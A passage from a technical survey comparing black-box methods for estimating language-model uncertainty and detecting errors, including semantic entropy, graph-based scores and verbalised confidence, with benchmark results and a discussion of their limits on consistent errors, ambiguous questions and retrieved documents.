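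The rescaling is needed partly because length normalisation replaces an answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and these normalised values can add up to more than 1. For example, two different four-token answers with a probability of 0.41 each have normalised probabilities of 0.80, which add up to 1.60. Farquhar and colleagues note that length normalisation has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification.

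Repeated answers can also distort the entropy estimate. Nguyen and colleagues' formula for semantic entropy adds up probabilities over samples, so it counts an answer once for each time it appears. Suppose a model gives two one-word answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and they appear seven and three times in a sample of ten. The weights are then 7 × 0.7 and 3 × 0.3, or 0.84 and 0.16 after rescaling, which gives an entropy of 0.43 instead of the true 0.61. Adding up the probabilities of distinct answers would give the right result here.

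Leinster and Cobbold's formula can combine both kinds of information because it accepts any shares p and any similarities Z. The table shows the order-1 diversity of the Zeus answers. The likelihood weights, taken from the earlier example, are 0.85 for the three Olympia answers together, 0.10 for "Greece" and 0.05 for "Corinth".

| Order-1 diversity | Equal weights | Likelihood weights |
|---|---|---|
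| **Strict groups** | 2.59 | 1.68 |
| **Soft similarity** | 1.91 | 1.38 |

Nguyen and colleagues' white-box version of SNNE partly combines likelihood weights with soft similarity. It weights answers by likelihood when averaging over them, but not when adding up each answer's similarities to the others.

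## Measured performance against semantic entropy and other scores

Lin and colleagues compared their graph scores with semantic entropy in 2023. The graph scores did much better with LLaMA and slightly worse with its successor. On TriviaQA with LLaMA, the AUARC was 85.27 for Deg, 79.15 for semantic entropy and 78.78 for NumSet. Ranking the questions at random gives 61.18 and ranking them perfectly gives 87.03, so Deg achieved 93% of the possible gain over random, semantic entropy 70% and NumSet 68%.

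The likelihood-weighted version of semantic entropy did worse than Deg, even though it used token probabilities and Deg used only the text. It scored less than half a point above NumSet, which also sorts the answers into groups but ignores how likely they are. Most of Deg's six-point lead over semantic entropy therefore probably came from using graded similarities instead of groups.

The comparison favoured Deg in one respect, because Lin and colleagues used 1,000 questions with known answers to choose the NLI temperature. Semantic entropy could not benefit from this tuning, because changing the temperature never changes which class is most likely. But tuning can't explain much of the gap, since Deg still scored 84.29 with word overlap, which has no temperature to tune.

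With LLaMA 2 the order reversed, and semantic entropy led Deg by less than a point, 93.99 to 93.05. That model's samples rarely mixed right and wrong answers, partly because of its lower sampling temperature. Semantic entropy may have scored higher because it uses token probabilities, which can help show whether one or two differing answers out of 20 are serious alternatives or flukes, but this is only a guess.

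### Four models from 2025

Wang and Zhang published a broader comparison in June 2026. They tested 24 black-box methods on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, and two stronger ones, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Three of their datasets, TriviaQA, CoQA and HotpotQA, have open-ended questions, and those in HotpotQA require combining several facts. They used 500 questions from each and set aside another 50 for tuning.

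The models reasoned step by step before answering. For each question, Wang and Zhang took the answer to be evaluated from a run at temperature 0.1 and computed the scores from five more answers sampled at temperature 1.0. They therefore tested all the sampling-based methods on the same answers, about 70% of which were correct. The table shows the AUROC in percent and uses the discrete version of semantic entropy.

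| Dataset | Model | Semantic entropy | EigV | Ecc | Deg | Kernel language entropy | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-4B | 81.02 | 80.79 | 80.94 | 83.70 | 83.43 | 83.79 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-30B | 82.43 | 82.70 | 81.27 | 83.72 | 83.74 | 84.41 |
| TriviaQA | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.80 | 75.06 | 72.12 | 71.93 | 71.81 | 72.22 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-5-mini | 70.83 | 76.39 | 73.15 | 73.95 | 74.02 | 72.41 |
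| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | 76.13 | 76.39 | 77.41 | 78.02 | 78.14 | 79.75 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-30B | 79.94 | 79.91 | 80.20 | 81.15 | 80.70 | 79.93 |
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.61 | 81.85 | 80.34 | 82.67 | 82.36 | 82.61 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-5-mini | 74.94 | 77.82 | 75.81 | 78.04 | 77.68 | 79.05 |
| CoQA | Qwen3-4B | 73.63 | 76.62 | 76.28 | 77.81 | 77.60 | 76.70 |
| CoQA | Qwen3-30B | 71.30 | 72.65 | 75.03 | 74.07 | 74.12 | 72.38 |
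| CoQA | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.16 | 81.27 | 80.25 | 81.37 | 81.99 | 82.48 |
| CoQA | GPT-5-mini | 69.25 | 69.62 | 73.00 | 71.72 | 71.39 | 73.59 |
| **Mean** | | **76.09** | **77.63** | **77.15** | **78.18** | **78.08** | **78.28** |

Semantic entropy lost to Deg in 11 of the 12 rows, to EigV in 10 and to Ecc in 8. With only five answers per question, Deg's average lead of 2.1 points must come from graded similarity, including its ability to break ties.

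The order changes in some rows. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on TriviaQA, semantic entropy was 0.9 points ahead of Deg, and EigV was 3.1 points ahead. EigV also had the best result of the six with GPT-5-mini on TriviaQA, but nearly the worst with the same model on CoQA. Ecc was the best graph score in two of the CoQA rows. (Wang and Zhang's Ecc is the average distance from the centre, not Lin and colleagues' original formula.)

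Many of these reversals could be noise. By a standard approximation, an AUROC measured on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points when half of the answers are wrong, as they were for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA. For GPT-5-mini, the standard error is about 4 points on TriviaQA, where 12% of the answers were wrong, and about 6 points on CoQA, where about 5% were wrong. Two scores computed from the same samples tend to fail on the same questions, so the gap between them is less noisy than either figure, but a gap of one or two points in a single row is still weak evidence that one score is better.

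Deg's lead over semantic entropy is more convincing because it appears in nearly every row. The rows are not independent, since all four models answered questions from the same datasets and one NLI model compared all the answers. Still, a true advantage of one to three points seems likely. A two-point advantage means that Deg correctly orders two more out of every 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The differences between Deg, kernel language entropy and SelfCheckGPT are too small to matter.

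SelfCheckGPT is an answer-level score and the other five are question-level, but its average is only 0.1 points above Deg's. In 2023 tests with LLaMA, switching Deg from question-level to answer-level scoring raised its AUROC by several points. The gap may be smaller here partly because Wang and Zhang took the judged answer from a nearly deterministic run.

Wang and Zhang also tested Semantic Embedding Uncertainty, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of the answers' vectors. With a fixed number of samples, it ranks questions in the same order as Deg with cosine similarities as edge weights. Semantic Embedding Uncertainty averaged 76.54, and Deg with entailment weights beat it in 10 of the 12 rows. Wang and Zhang suggest that two answers can have similar vectors but give different names or dates, which an NLI model is more likely to detect.

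Rewording the question did not improve performance on average. SPUQ, which gives the model the original question and four rewritten versions, averaged 77.58. It was 4.6 points better than Deg with GPT-5-mini on TriviaQA but 7.4 points worse with Qwen3-4B on CoQA. CoQA questions depend on the earlier conversation, so rewriting them may be more likely to change their meaning slightly.

### Asking the model how confident it is

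Another text-based signal is the model's own stated confidence, which researchers call verbalised confidence. In the simplest version that Wang and Zhang tested, the model reasons, answers and then gives its confidence as a number. This method had an average AUROC of 72.15 from a single reply, well below the graph scores.

A method called Verbalized Probability Distribution (VPD) did better. The model lists several candidate answers in one reply and assigns each a probability, with an extra option for "none of the above", so that the probabilities sum to 1. Wang and Zhang also asked for five such replies at temperature 1.0, grouped the answers by meaning, averaged the stated probabilities within each group and chose an answer from the group with the highest average. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the three datasets.

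| Model | Deg, five samples | VPD, one reply | VPD, five replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79.8 | 76.5 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 79.6 | 75.0 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 75.4 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.6 | 81.7 | 80.9 |
| **Mean** | **78.2** | **77.1** | **82.5** |

On average, a single VPD reply came within about a point of Deg with a fifth as many calls. With GPT-5-mini, it was seven points better. With an equal number of calls, VPD led Deg by 4.4 points on average, about twice Deg's lead over semantic entropy. Deg was ahead only for the two Qwen models on TriviaQA, by a point or less.

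The comparison is imperfect because five-reply VPD selects its own answers, so the two AUROCs describe different sets. VPD's answers were slightly more accurate than the ones Deg scored (70.5% against 69.6%), but a difference of about one point is unlikely to explain most of the gap in AUROC. Wang and Zhang think VPD works well because the model has to compare several candidates instead of rating only one. A model can also express doubt about an answer it would repeat every time, which no measure of disagreement can detect.

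Stated confidence may reflect a style the model has learned more than what it knows. Wang and Zhang warn that it can also be sensitive to the wording of the prompt. They tested a method that converts phrases such as "I am not very sure" into numbers. This method had the lowest average of the four verbalised methods, both with one reply (69.84) and with five (79.02).

Hybrid methods combine stated confidence with agreement. SteerConf asks the question several times with prompts that push the model towards more or less caution, then multiplies the average stated confidence by a measure of how stable that confidence was and by the share of responses that gave the most common answer. It had the highest average AUROC of all the methods, 82.64. DiNCo lowers the stated confidence in an answer if the model is also confident in contradictory answers, then averages the result with a consistency score.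 Its average AUROC was 81.65.

Combining signals doesn't always help. BSDetector, which gives agreement a weight of 0.7 and the model's rating of its own answer ("correct", "incorrect" or "not sure") a weight of 0.3, averaged 77.61, slightly less than Deg alone. None of the 24 methods combined Deg with VPD, an obvious combination to try.

Wang and Zhang's fourth dataset was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which they chose because models are prone to hallucinate on it. They did not run the graph scores on this dataset, but the semantic entropy result also applies to Deg if two answers match only when they choose the same option. Deg then ranks sets of five answers in the same order as discrete entropy, so the two scores have the same AUROC. That AUROC was 69.20, compared with 84.43 for VPD with five replies and 85.81 for T3, a method in which the model first writes an argument for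 every option.

### Three older models on four tasks

Agnimo and colleagues compared a larger set of 46 methods, many of them white-box, on weaker models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2).

Two of the four tasks were to give the short and long factual answers described earlier. The third tested faithfulness to a supplied text, using RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and texts written from structured data. Human annotators had marked every passage that the source contradicted or did not support, and a response with any marked passage counted as an error. In the fourth task, the models had to recognise that the thing they were asked about does not exist.

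The table shows the AUROC for two of the models, with Mistral 7B first and Llama 2 7B second in each cell. EigV, Deg and Ecc use entailment weights, and semantic entropy is the likelihood-weighted version.

| Score | Short answers | Long answers | Faithfulness | Non-existent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumSet | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.44 / 0.45 |
| EigV | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.29 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
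| Deg | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.29 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.48 |
| Ecc | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.29 / 0.51 | 0.57 / 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.32 / 0.46 | 0.66 / 0.55 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.76 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.57 |
| Length of the answer | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.66 / 0.57 |

On short answers, the graph scores matched semantic entropy for Llama 2 7B and beat it by 3 to 7 points for Mistral. Deg averaged 0.75 over all three models and semantic entropy averaged 0.68, which implies roughly 0.73 and 0.59 for Llama 2 13B. The standard deviations for short answers are between 0.01 and 0.03, so the differences among the graph scores are mostly noise, unlike the 0.14 gap between Deg and semantic entropy for Llama 2 13B.

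The way Agnimo and colleagues weighted the samples may have contributed. They left out Farquhar and colleagues' adjustment for length, so a one-word answer can outweigh several full sentences that disagree with it and push the entropy close to zero. The discrete version of semantic entropy, which a user without token probabilities would compute, would avoid this. It was not among the 46 estimators, so the result is little evidence of how well it performs.

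The white-box baseline, the probability of the answer, needs no extra samples and no NLI model. On short answers, it was within about five points of the best graph score for both models in the table. Agnimo and colleagues recommend it as an efficient baseline for users who can get token probabilities.

### Disagreement and faithfulness to a source

On the faithfulness task, the graph scores were useless for Llama 2 7B and misleading for Mistral. Mistral's AUROC of 0.29 means that its samples usually agreed more with each other on inputs where it had written something unsupported. Rejecting the most uncertain responses would therefore have left a worse set on average, as the prediction-rejection ratio of −0.38 for Deg shows.

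Agnimo and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The three kinds of text may differ both in how similar the responses are and in how many unsupported details they contain. For example, descriptions written from the same structured data may resemble each other closely and still contain more unsupported details than short answers do. A score that mostly reflects the kind of text would then rank the responses in the wrong order.

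Response length also matters, since a longer response has more room for an error. For Llama 2 13B, the share of responses with an unsupported passage rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth to 0.85 in the longest. The number of tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.75 for that model, better than any of the 46 estimators. Within each fifth, however, its AUROC was close to chance.

Averaged over all four tasks and three models, the length of the answer had a higher AUROC (0.62) than the best graph score, Ecc with contradiction weights (0.57). Length's advantage came entirely from the faithfulness and non-existence tasks, and it was much worse than Ecc on short and long factual answers.

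### Rankings that don't carry over

Agnimo and colleagues ranked all their estimators on each combination of task and model, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With the model fixed, the average τ between tasks was only 0.09 to 0.13, so an estimator that beats another on one task has about a 55% chance of beating it on a different task.

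Rankings carried over better between models. With the task fixed, τ was 0.71 for long answers and 0.66 for short ones, but only 0.34 for faithfulness and 0.30 for non-existent things. A test on one model's short answers is therefore reasonable evidence about another model's short answers, but poor evidence about its summaries. All three models are old and fairly small, so newer ones may behave differently.

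Agnimo and colleagues relabelled the answers with a Qwen model in place of Llama 3.1 70B. The Qwen model labelled fewer of the long answers as errors, but the comparison between estimators hardly changed.

Other ways of labelling answers as correct or incorrect can affect the results more. Agnimo and colleagues cite Ielanskyi and colleagues (2025), who found that switching between word-overlap measures and different language-model judges substantially changes the ranking of the methods, and Santilli and colleagues (2025), who showed that answer length can bias both an uncertainty score and the measure of correctness. If both depend on length, they will appear to agree even if the score contains no information about errors.

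### The number of samples

Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and various others the rest of the time. Five samples will then all agree about 33% of the time, ten samples 11% of the time and twenty samples 1% of the time. With five samples, about a third of such questions therefore look the same as questions that the model always answers the same way, and no formula applied to the five texts can distinguish the two kinds of question.

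This suggests that extra samples should help, with diminishing returns. EigV's results with LLaMA fit this pattern, since going from three answers to five helped about as much as going from five to twenty.

Wang and Zhang varied the number of samples for Qwen3-4B. The AUROC of the sampling-based methods generally rose with more samples, while that of the verbalised methods fluctuated without a steady gain. Their main results, which use five samples, may therefore understate Deg's performance relative to VPD. With only five calls, asking for a stated probability in each would still work better.

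More candidates can also hurt if they are not random samples, as with most of the AMR parsers that Kumar and colleagues tested in October 2026.

### From scores to probabilities

None of the raw scores is the probability that an answer is correct. Even 1 − U_Deg, which lies between 0 and 1, can't fall below 0.2 with five sampled answers, however often the model is wrong. A value of 1 means only that the answers agree.

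Wang and Zhang used their 50 tuning questions to fit a rising curve that turns each score into a probability, except for VPD, which outputs probabilities directly. They then measured the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better for both. The table gives averages over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, in percent.

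| Method | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| EigV | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Ecc | 16.3 | 17.7 |
| Deg | 13.5 | 15.7 |
| Kernel language entropy | 13.3 | 15.8 |
| VPD, one reply | 14.1 | 16.9 |
| VPD, five replies | 8.6 | 12.7 |

An ECE of 13.5 means that Deg's confidence was typically off by more than 13 percentage points. Ignoring the sampled answers and always using the model's overall accuracy on the dataset as the confidence would give an average Brier score of about 16. Deg's score is barely better than that, and those of EigV and Ecc are worse, although all three measures rank the answers far better than chance.

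Fifty questions are probably too few to learn how to rescale the scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered about 90% of the CoQA questions correctly, so a random 50 would contain only about five wrong answers to learn from. Deg's Brier score on CoQA was 14.2, compared with 8.7 for assigning every answer 90% confidence. Rescaling worked much better in the experiments with the trained graph network, where it brought a graph score's ECE below 9 percentage points on every dataset.

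A confidence score can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. When Qwen3-4B stated its confidence directly on HotpotQA, the ECE was 64. It was right about 26% of the time, so its stated confidence must have averaged around 90%. The AUROC was still 73, because that confidence was somewhat lower when the model was wrong.

A fitted curve also works only if higher uncertainty goes with lower quality throughout the range. Agnimo and colleagues tested this with the rank-calibration error, which sorts the responses into ten equal groups by uncertainty and checks whether average quality falls from each group to the next. The error is 0 for a perfect order and about 0.5 for a reversed one. Deg with entailment weights had an error of 0.07 for Mistral's short answers, so a rising curve would fit well. On the faithfulness task its error was 0.49, which no rising curve can correct. A user would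 find this out only by checking a sample of responses against their sources.

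## What disagreement between answers cannot show

All the graph scores depend only on the similarity matrix W, so two questions with the same matrix get the same scores. Suppose a model is asked two questions ten times each, and it gives the same right answer every time to the first and the same wrong answer every time to the second. Every entry of both matrices is 1, so every score assigns both questions the lowest possible uncertainty.

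### The clustering argument

Chen and colleagues, whose *Position* paper describes EigV as a form of spectral clustering, build a general critique around this problem. Their argument has four steps:

1. The common uncertainty scores are forms of unsupervised clustering, which groups data without knowing any correct labels.
2. Clustering measures how consistent the data are with each other.
3. Consistent answers can be false.
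4. The scores therefore miss the errors that a model repeats confidently.

The clustering claim is clearly true of NumSet and semantic entropy, which sort the answers into groups. It is also reasonable for EigV and Ecc, which use the same matrix as spectral clustering. It fits Deg less well, because an average pairwise dissimilarity involves no groups. Chen and colleagues extend the claim to P(true), where the model rates its own answer. In their plot of Qwen2.5-32B's internal states, answers with a high P(true) lie apart from the others. But this is weak evidence of clustering, because almost anything a model can output about an answer would also be reflected in its internal states.

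The conclusion holds without the clustering claim, because the scores compare the sampled answers only with each other. The NLI model adds outside information about which sentences agree, but not about which are true. How often consistent answers are false remains an empirical question.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted these errors. They took a model's answer at temperature 0, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5, and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 entailed each other. On SciQ, a set of science questions, they tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. (Some of these errors would probably have varied at temperature 1.)

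They then measured how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the range of AUROC across four models and two datasets, SciQ and TriviaQA.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(true) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

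The result for semantic entropy follows almost by definition. If every error in the test has an entropy of 0, no correct answer can have a lower one, so the AUROC is half the share of correct answers that also have an entropy of 0 and can't exceed 0.5. (The two values slightly above 0.5 suggest that the entropy came from other samples or a slightly different grouping.) The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't force those methods to do worse. Repeated errors are hard to detect even with access to the model's internals, though not impossible.

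### Ranking errors without measuring truth

A score can be useful without measuring truth, as long as it is higher, on average, when the model is wrong. The graph scores usually meet this condition on short factual questions.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Its answers vary on 150 of the wrong ones and on 100 of the 800 right ones. Rejecting every question with varying answers leaves 700 right and 50 wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 6.7%. But the remaining 750 questions all have the same score, so no stricter threshold can remove the last 50 errors without rejecting everything.

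A score based only on whether the answers vary has an AUROC of 0.81 here. Suppose a better model makes the same 50 repeated errors but only 30 errors where its answers vary, as the trend on SciQ would suggest, and its answers still vary on an eighth of the questions it gets right. The AUROC drops to 0.63, and rejecting the varying answers only lowers the error rate from 8% to 5.8%. The score works as before, but most of the errors it could catch are gone. This may be one reason Deg had its lowest average AUROC with GPT-5-mini in Wang and Zhang's tests.

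The reply holds when most errors are guesses and the rest are acceptable in the application, but not when a single confident error could do serious harm, as with a drug dose, or when the model has learned a falsehood. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about AUROC, which they think mostly reflects easy cases.

They also discuss a more philosophical objection, that uncertainty should describe what a model believes. On this view, a low uncertainty score for a firmly held falsehood is accurate, and the error is in the model's belief. They accept that measuring belief is useful in research, but argue that a safeguard has to be judged by whether it catches errors. Researchers already do this when they evaluate uncertainty measures by AUROC, which is calculated from correctness labels.

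As a stricter test, they propose keeping the rate of false alarms on correct answers below 0.1% and measuring the share of errors caught. This seems to test the wrong end of the ranking, because so strict a limit flags only the highest uncertainty scores, whereas confident errors have the lowest. It would be more relevant to measure the error rate among the answers a system accepts or, as they also suggest, to compute the AUROC only on questions with low uncertainty.

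### How far the scores pick out the same questions

Chen and colleagues also argue that the scores can't all be measuring uncertainty, because the questions rated most uncertain differ from score to score. They compared the most uncertain questions according to semantic entropy, EigV and P(true), using Qwen2.5-32B on a science dataset called QASC. The table gives the Jaccard similarity of each pair of selections, which is the number of questions in both selections divided by the number in at least one. If each selection were a random share p of the questions, the expected similarity would be about p/(2 − p).

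| Pair | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and EigV | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Semantic entropy and P(true) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| EigV and P(true) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Two random selections | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The smallest selections made by semantic entropy and EigV share 24% of their questions, as mentioned earlier. The larger selections share 28% and 42%, compared with 20% and 30% by chance. The two scores agree more than they would by chance, but surprisingly little given that they use the same kind of information.

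Tied scores could explain part of the low overlap. QASC is a multiple-choice dataset with eight options per question, and a capable model will often choose the same option every time. Suppose the answers differ in meaning on only 5% of the questions, and both scores rank those questions highest. If each score then fills the rest of its top tenth at random, the Jaccard similarity is about 0.36, even though the scores agree on which questions have differing answers. The pattern in the table fits this explanation. Semantic entropy, which often produces ties, is in both pairs with low overlap, while EigV and P(true), which rarely produce ties, overlap more with each other.

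Graded similarity is also of little use for multiple-choice questions, since one option is right and the others are wrong however close their wording. These results come from one model and one dataset, and they provide little evidence about open-ended questions.

Even without ties, a low overlap between two scores' top tenths wouldn't prove that the scores are useless. If 40% of a model's answers are wrong, both scores could have only wrong answers in their top tenths and still have no question in common.

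### Questions with several right answers

Disagreement can also be high when none of the answers is wrong, as with the two defensible years for the Eagles' Super Bowl win. To measure this effect, *Why Don't You Know?* uses 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has a single right answer. The second has several and accepts any of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third omits information needed to answer, so the only correct response is to ask for clarification. The table shows the prediction-rejection ratio, averaged over GPT-4.1 and four open models. The graph scores with edge weights use entailment.

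| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified | All three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumSet | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| EigV | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Ecc | 0.553 | 0.415 | 0.397 | 0.380 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

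All the scores get worse at telling correct responses from errors when a question has several right answers or leaves out information, but for opposite reasons. Having several right answers raises the uncertainty of correct responses, so they look more like errors. When information was missing, the models almost never asked for clarification. They tended to pick one interpretation and stick to it, and their uncertainty was lower than when they answered a clear question wrongly, so these errors looked more like correct responses.

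No threshold can fix both problems, because one requires a higher threshold and the other a lower one. The right action also depends on why the answers disagree, which a system can't determine from a single number. It should look up a fact it doesn't know, give any one answer when several are valid, and ask the user when the question is unclear.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that existing scores perform almost at random on ambiguous questions. According to the summary in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026), the 2025 paper also proved that a consistency score is guaranteed to track a model's lack of knowledge only when the question has no aleatoric uncertainty.

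The sampled answers contain little information about whether a question is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that, with Llama 3.1 8B, the number of meanings among the answers predicted ambiguity with an AUROC of only 0.54 on AmbigQA, a dataset of naturally ambiguous questions. Classifiers that use the model's internal states reached 0.71 to 0.73. Giving an error predictor a separate estimate of ambiguity improved its prediction-rejection ratio, in some cases by more than 0.10. The six methods they tested included semantic entropy but none of the graph scores. They also estimate that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA are underspecified, so the problem affects even datasets that seem unambiguous.

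### Rewording a question to detect ambiguity

If a question has two readings, a small change in wording might push the model from one to the other. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to turn EigV into a test for ambiguity. Its black-box version makes small changes to the question by fixed rules, such as replacing a word with a synonym, expanding "Who's" to "Who is", or adding "According to the passage" at the start. It then computes a single EigV from the pooled answers to the original and reworded questions.

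The rewording rules deliberately ignore what the question means, because a language model asked to paraphrase an ambiguous question tends to settle on one reading, which removes the ambiguity before anyone can measure it. On AQuA, a set of questions about images, replacing small token-level changes with a language model's paraphrases reduced AUROC from 0.708 to 0.637. EigV without rewording scored 0.644.

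The next table compares plain EigV with the black-box version at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. Each cell gives the AUROC for the Qwen, Llama and Gemma rows of the experiment, in that order. (For images, InternVL3 takes the place of Llama.)

| Dataset | Plain EigV | EigV over reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA (conversations) | 0.52 / 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.62 / 0.63 / 0.65 |
| AmbigQA with a Wikipedia passage | 0.50 / 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.63 / 0.50 / 0.52 |
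| AQuA (images) | 0.64 / 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.75 / 0.79 |
| VQ-FA (images) | 0.56 / 0.58 / 0.51 | 0.56 / 0.60 / 0.59 |

Rewording the question clearly helps on AQuA and probably helps on Abg-CoQA, where the test used only 200 questions. On AmbigQA, it made results worse for two of the three models, possibly because the long passage leads the model to one reading however the question is worded.

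The gains are hard to interpret, partly because EigV tends to grow with the number of answers. Different questions allow different numbers of rewordings, so part of the score may reflect how many rewording rules applied. The method also detects instability in general, not only ambiguity. Asking Qwen3-4B again with the detected rewordings raised accuracy on AmbigQA by 18 points for unambiguous questions and 14 for ambiguous ones.

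Rewording an ambiguous question still doesn't reveal the ambiguity if the model favors one reading so strongly that small changes in wording don't affect it. With Gemma on AQuA, the method missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions. For at least 69 of those, Gemma gave at most two different answers across all the rewordings.

### Retrieved documents

Many applications search for documents and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A document gives the model something to copy, so its answers become more alike even when the document is bad. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* reports the following average scores on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure entities, with ten sampled answers per question.

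| Documents in the prompt | Llama 2: EigV / Deg / Ecc | Mistral: EigV / Deg / Ecc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 / 0.52 / 0.71 | 4.18 / 0.48 / 0.68 |
| Irrelevant | 2.28 / 0.32 / 0.54 | 1.08 / 0.05 / 0.03 |
| Relevant | 1.17 / 0.05 / 0.10 | 1.08 / 0.03 / 0.04 |

For Mistral, an irrelevant document lowered uncertainty about as much as one containing the answer.

The same study proposes five axioms for how uncertainty should change when documents are added. The last column shows how EigV actually changed for Llama 2 on PopQA. The first four rows use documents found by BM25, a keyword search method, and the last row uses irrelevant documents.

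| Axiom | Model's answer | What the documents do | Uncertainty should | EigV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays the same | Support it | Fall | 1.95 → 1.17 |
| 2 | Stays the same | Contradict it | Rise | 2.45 → 1.34 |
| 3 | Changes | Support the new answer, contradict the old | Fall | 4.13 → 1.14 |
| 4 | Changes | Contradict the new answer, support the old | Rise | 2.59 → 1.45 |
| 5 | Stays the same | Have nothing to do with it | Stay about the same | 2.27 → 2.22 |

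Deg and Ecc follow the same pattern. All three scores fall in all four cases, so they satisfy axioms 1 and 3 but violate axioms 2 and 4. They satisfy axiom 5 on PopQA but not on Natural Questions or TriviaQA, where all three rise for Llama 2. Axiom 5 covers only questions whose answer stayed the same, so the large drop from irrelevant documents on PopQA must come from questions whose answer changed.

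Axioms 2 and 4 may be too strict for any score based on samples. The main test assumes that the documents are correct and counts a wrong answer as one they contradict. But a search can return a misleading document, and a model that copies from it will be consistent and wrong. The scores also violated both axioms in a second version of the test, which used an NLI model to compare the documents with the answers.

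The proposed correction multiplies the uncertainty score by a factor that depends on the documents:

U_corrected = (k₄ − k₁E − k₂R₁ − k₃R₂) × U

E is the similarity between the model's answers with and without the documents. R₁ measures how well the documents support the answer given without them, and R₂ measures how well they support the answer given with them. The best version computed R₁ and R₂ with MiniCheck, a fact-checking model. The fitted values were k₁ = k₂ = 0.05, k₃ = 0.90 and k₄ = 1.20, so the factor runs from 0.20 to 1.20 and depends almost entirely on whether the documents support the final answer.

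With Llama 2, this raised the AUROC of EigV from 63.9 to 73.6 on Natural Questions, from 70.0 to 78.3 on TriviaQA and from 62.4 to 72.2 on PopQA. The AUROC of Ecc rose by 6.7 to 9.3 points. The scores still violated axiom 2 on most of the questions it covers, because a factor of at most 1.20 rarely makes up for the fall in the score itself.

Multiplying also has a drawback for Deg and Ecc, which are 0 when all the answers agree and remain 0 whatever the documents contain. EigV is never below 1, so the correction can still separate supported answers from unsupported ones. Testing R₂ alone would be useful, because much of the gain may come from checking the answer against the documents rather than from the sampled answers.

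### Models whose answers hardly vary

Chen and colleagues note that the AUROC often approaches 0.5 as the sampling temperature nears zero, where the answers stop varying. They object to reporting only the best setting and suggest averaging the AUROC over a range of temperatures. This would show how fragile a score is, but a user who knows the temperature in advance needs only the result at that setting.

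Some models vary little even at a normal temperature. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one group for 40% of the questions when grouped by shared word pairs, and for 79% when grouped by text embeddings. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 increased the 40% to 62%, but raising it to 1.5 only reduced it to 38%.

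Unanimous answers are no problem if the model knows the subject, but Liu compared versions of the same model and found evidence that training also contributes to unanimity. Qwen3-14B's answers all fell into one group on 1.0% of questions before it was trained to follow instructions and on 28.5% afterwards. In another family of models, the share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after training on example answers, and 4.0% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The effect varies widely, and the share was only 0.5% for one model trained with a different recipe.

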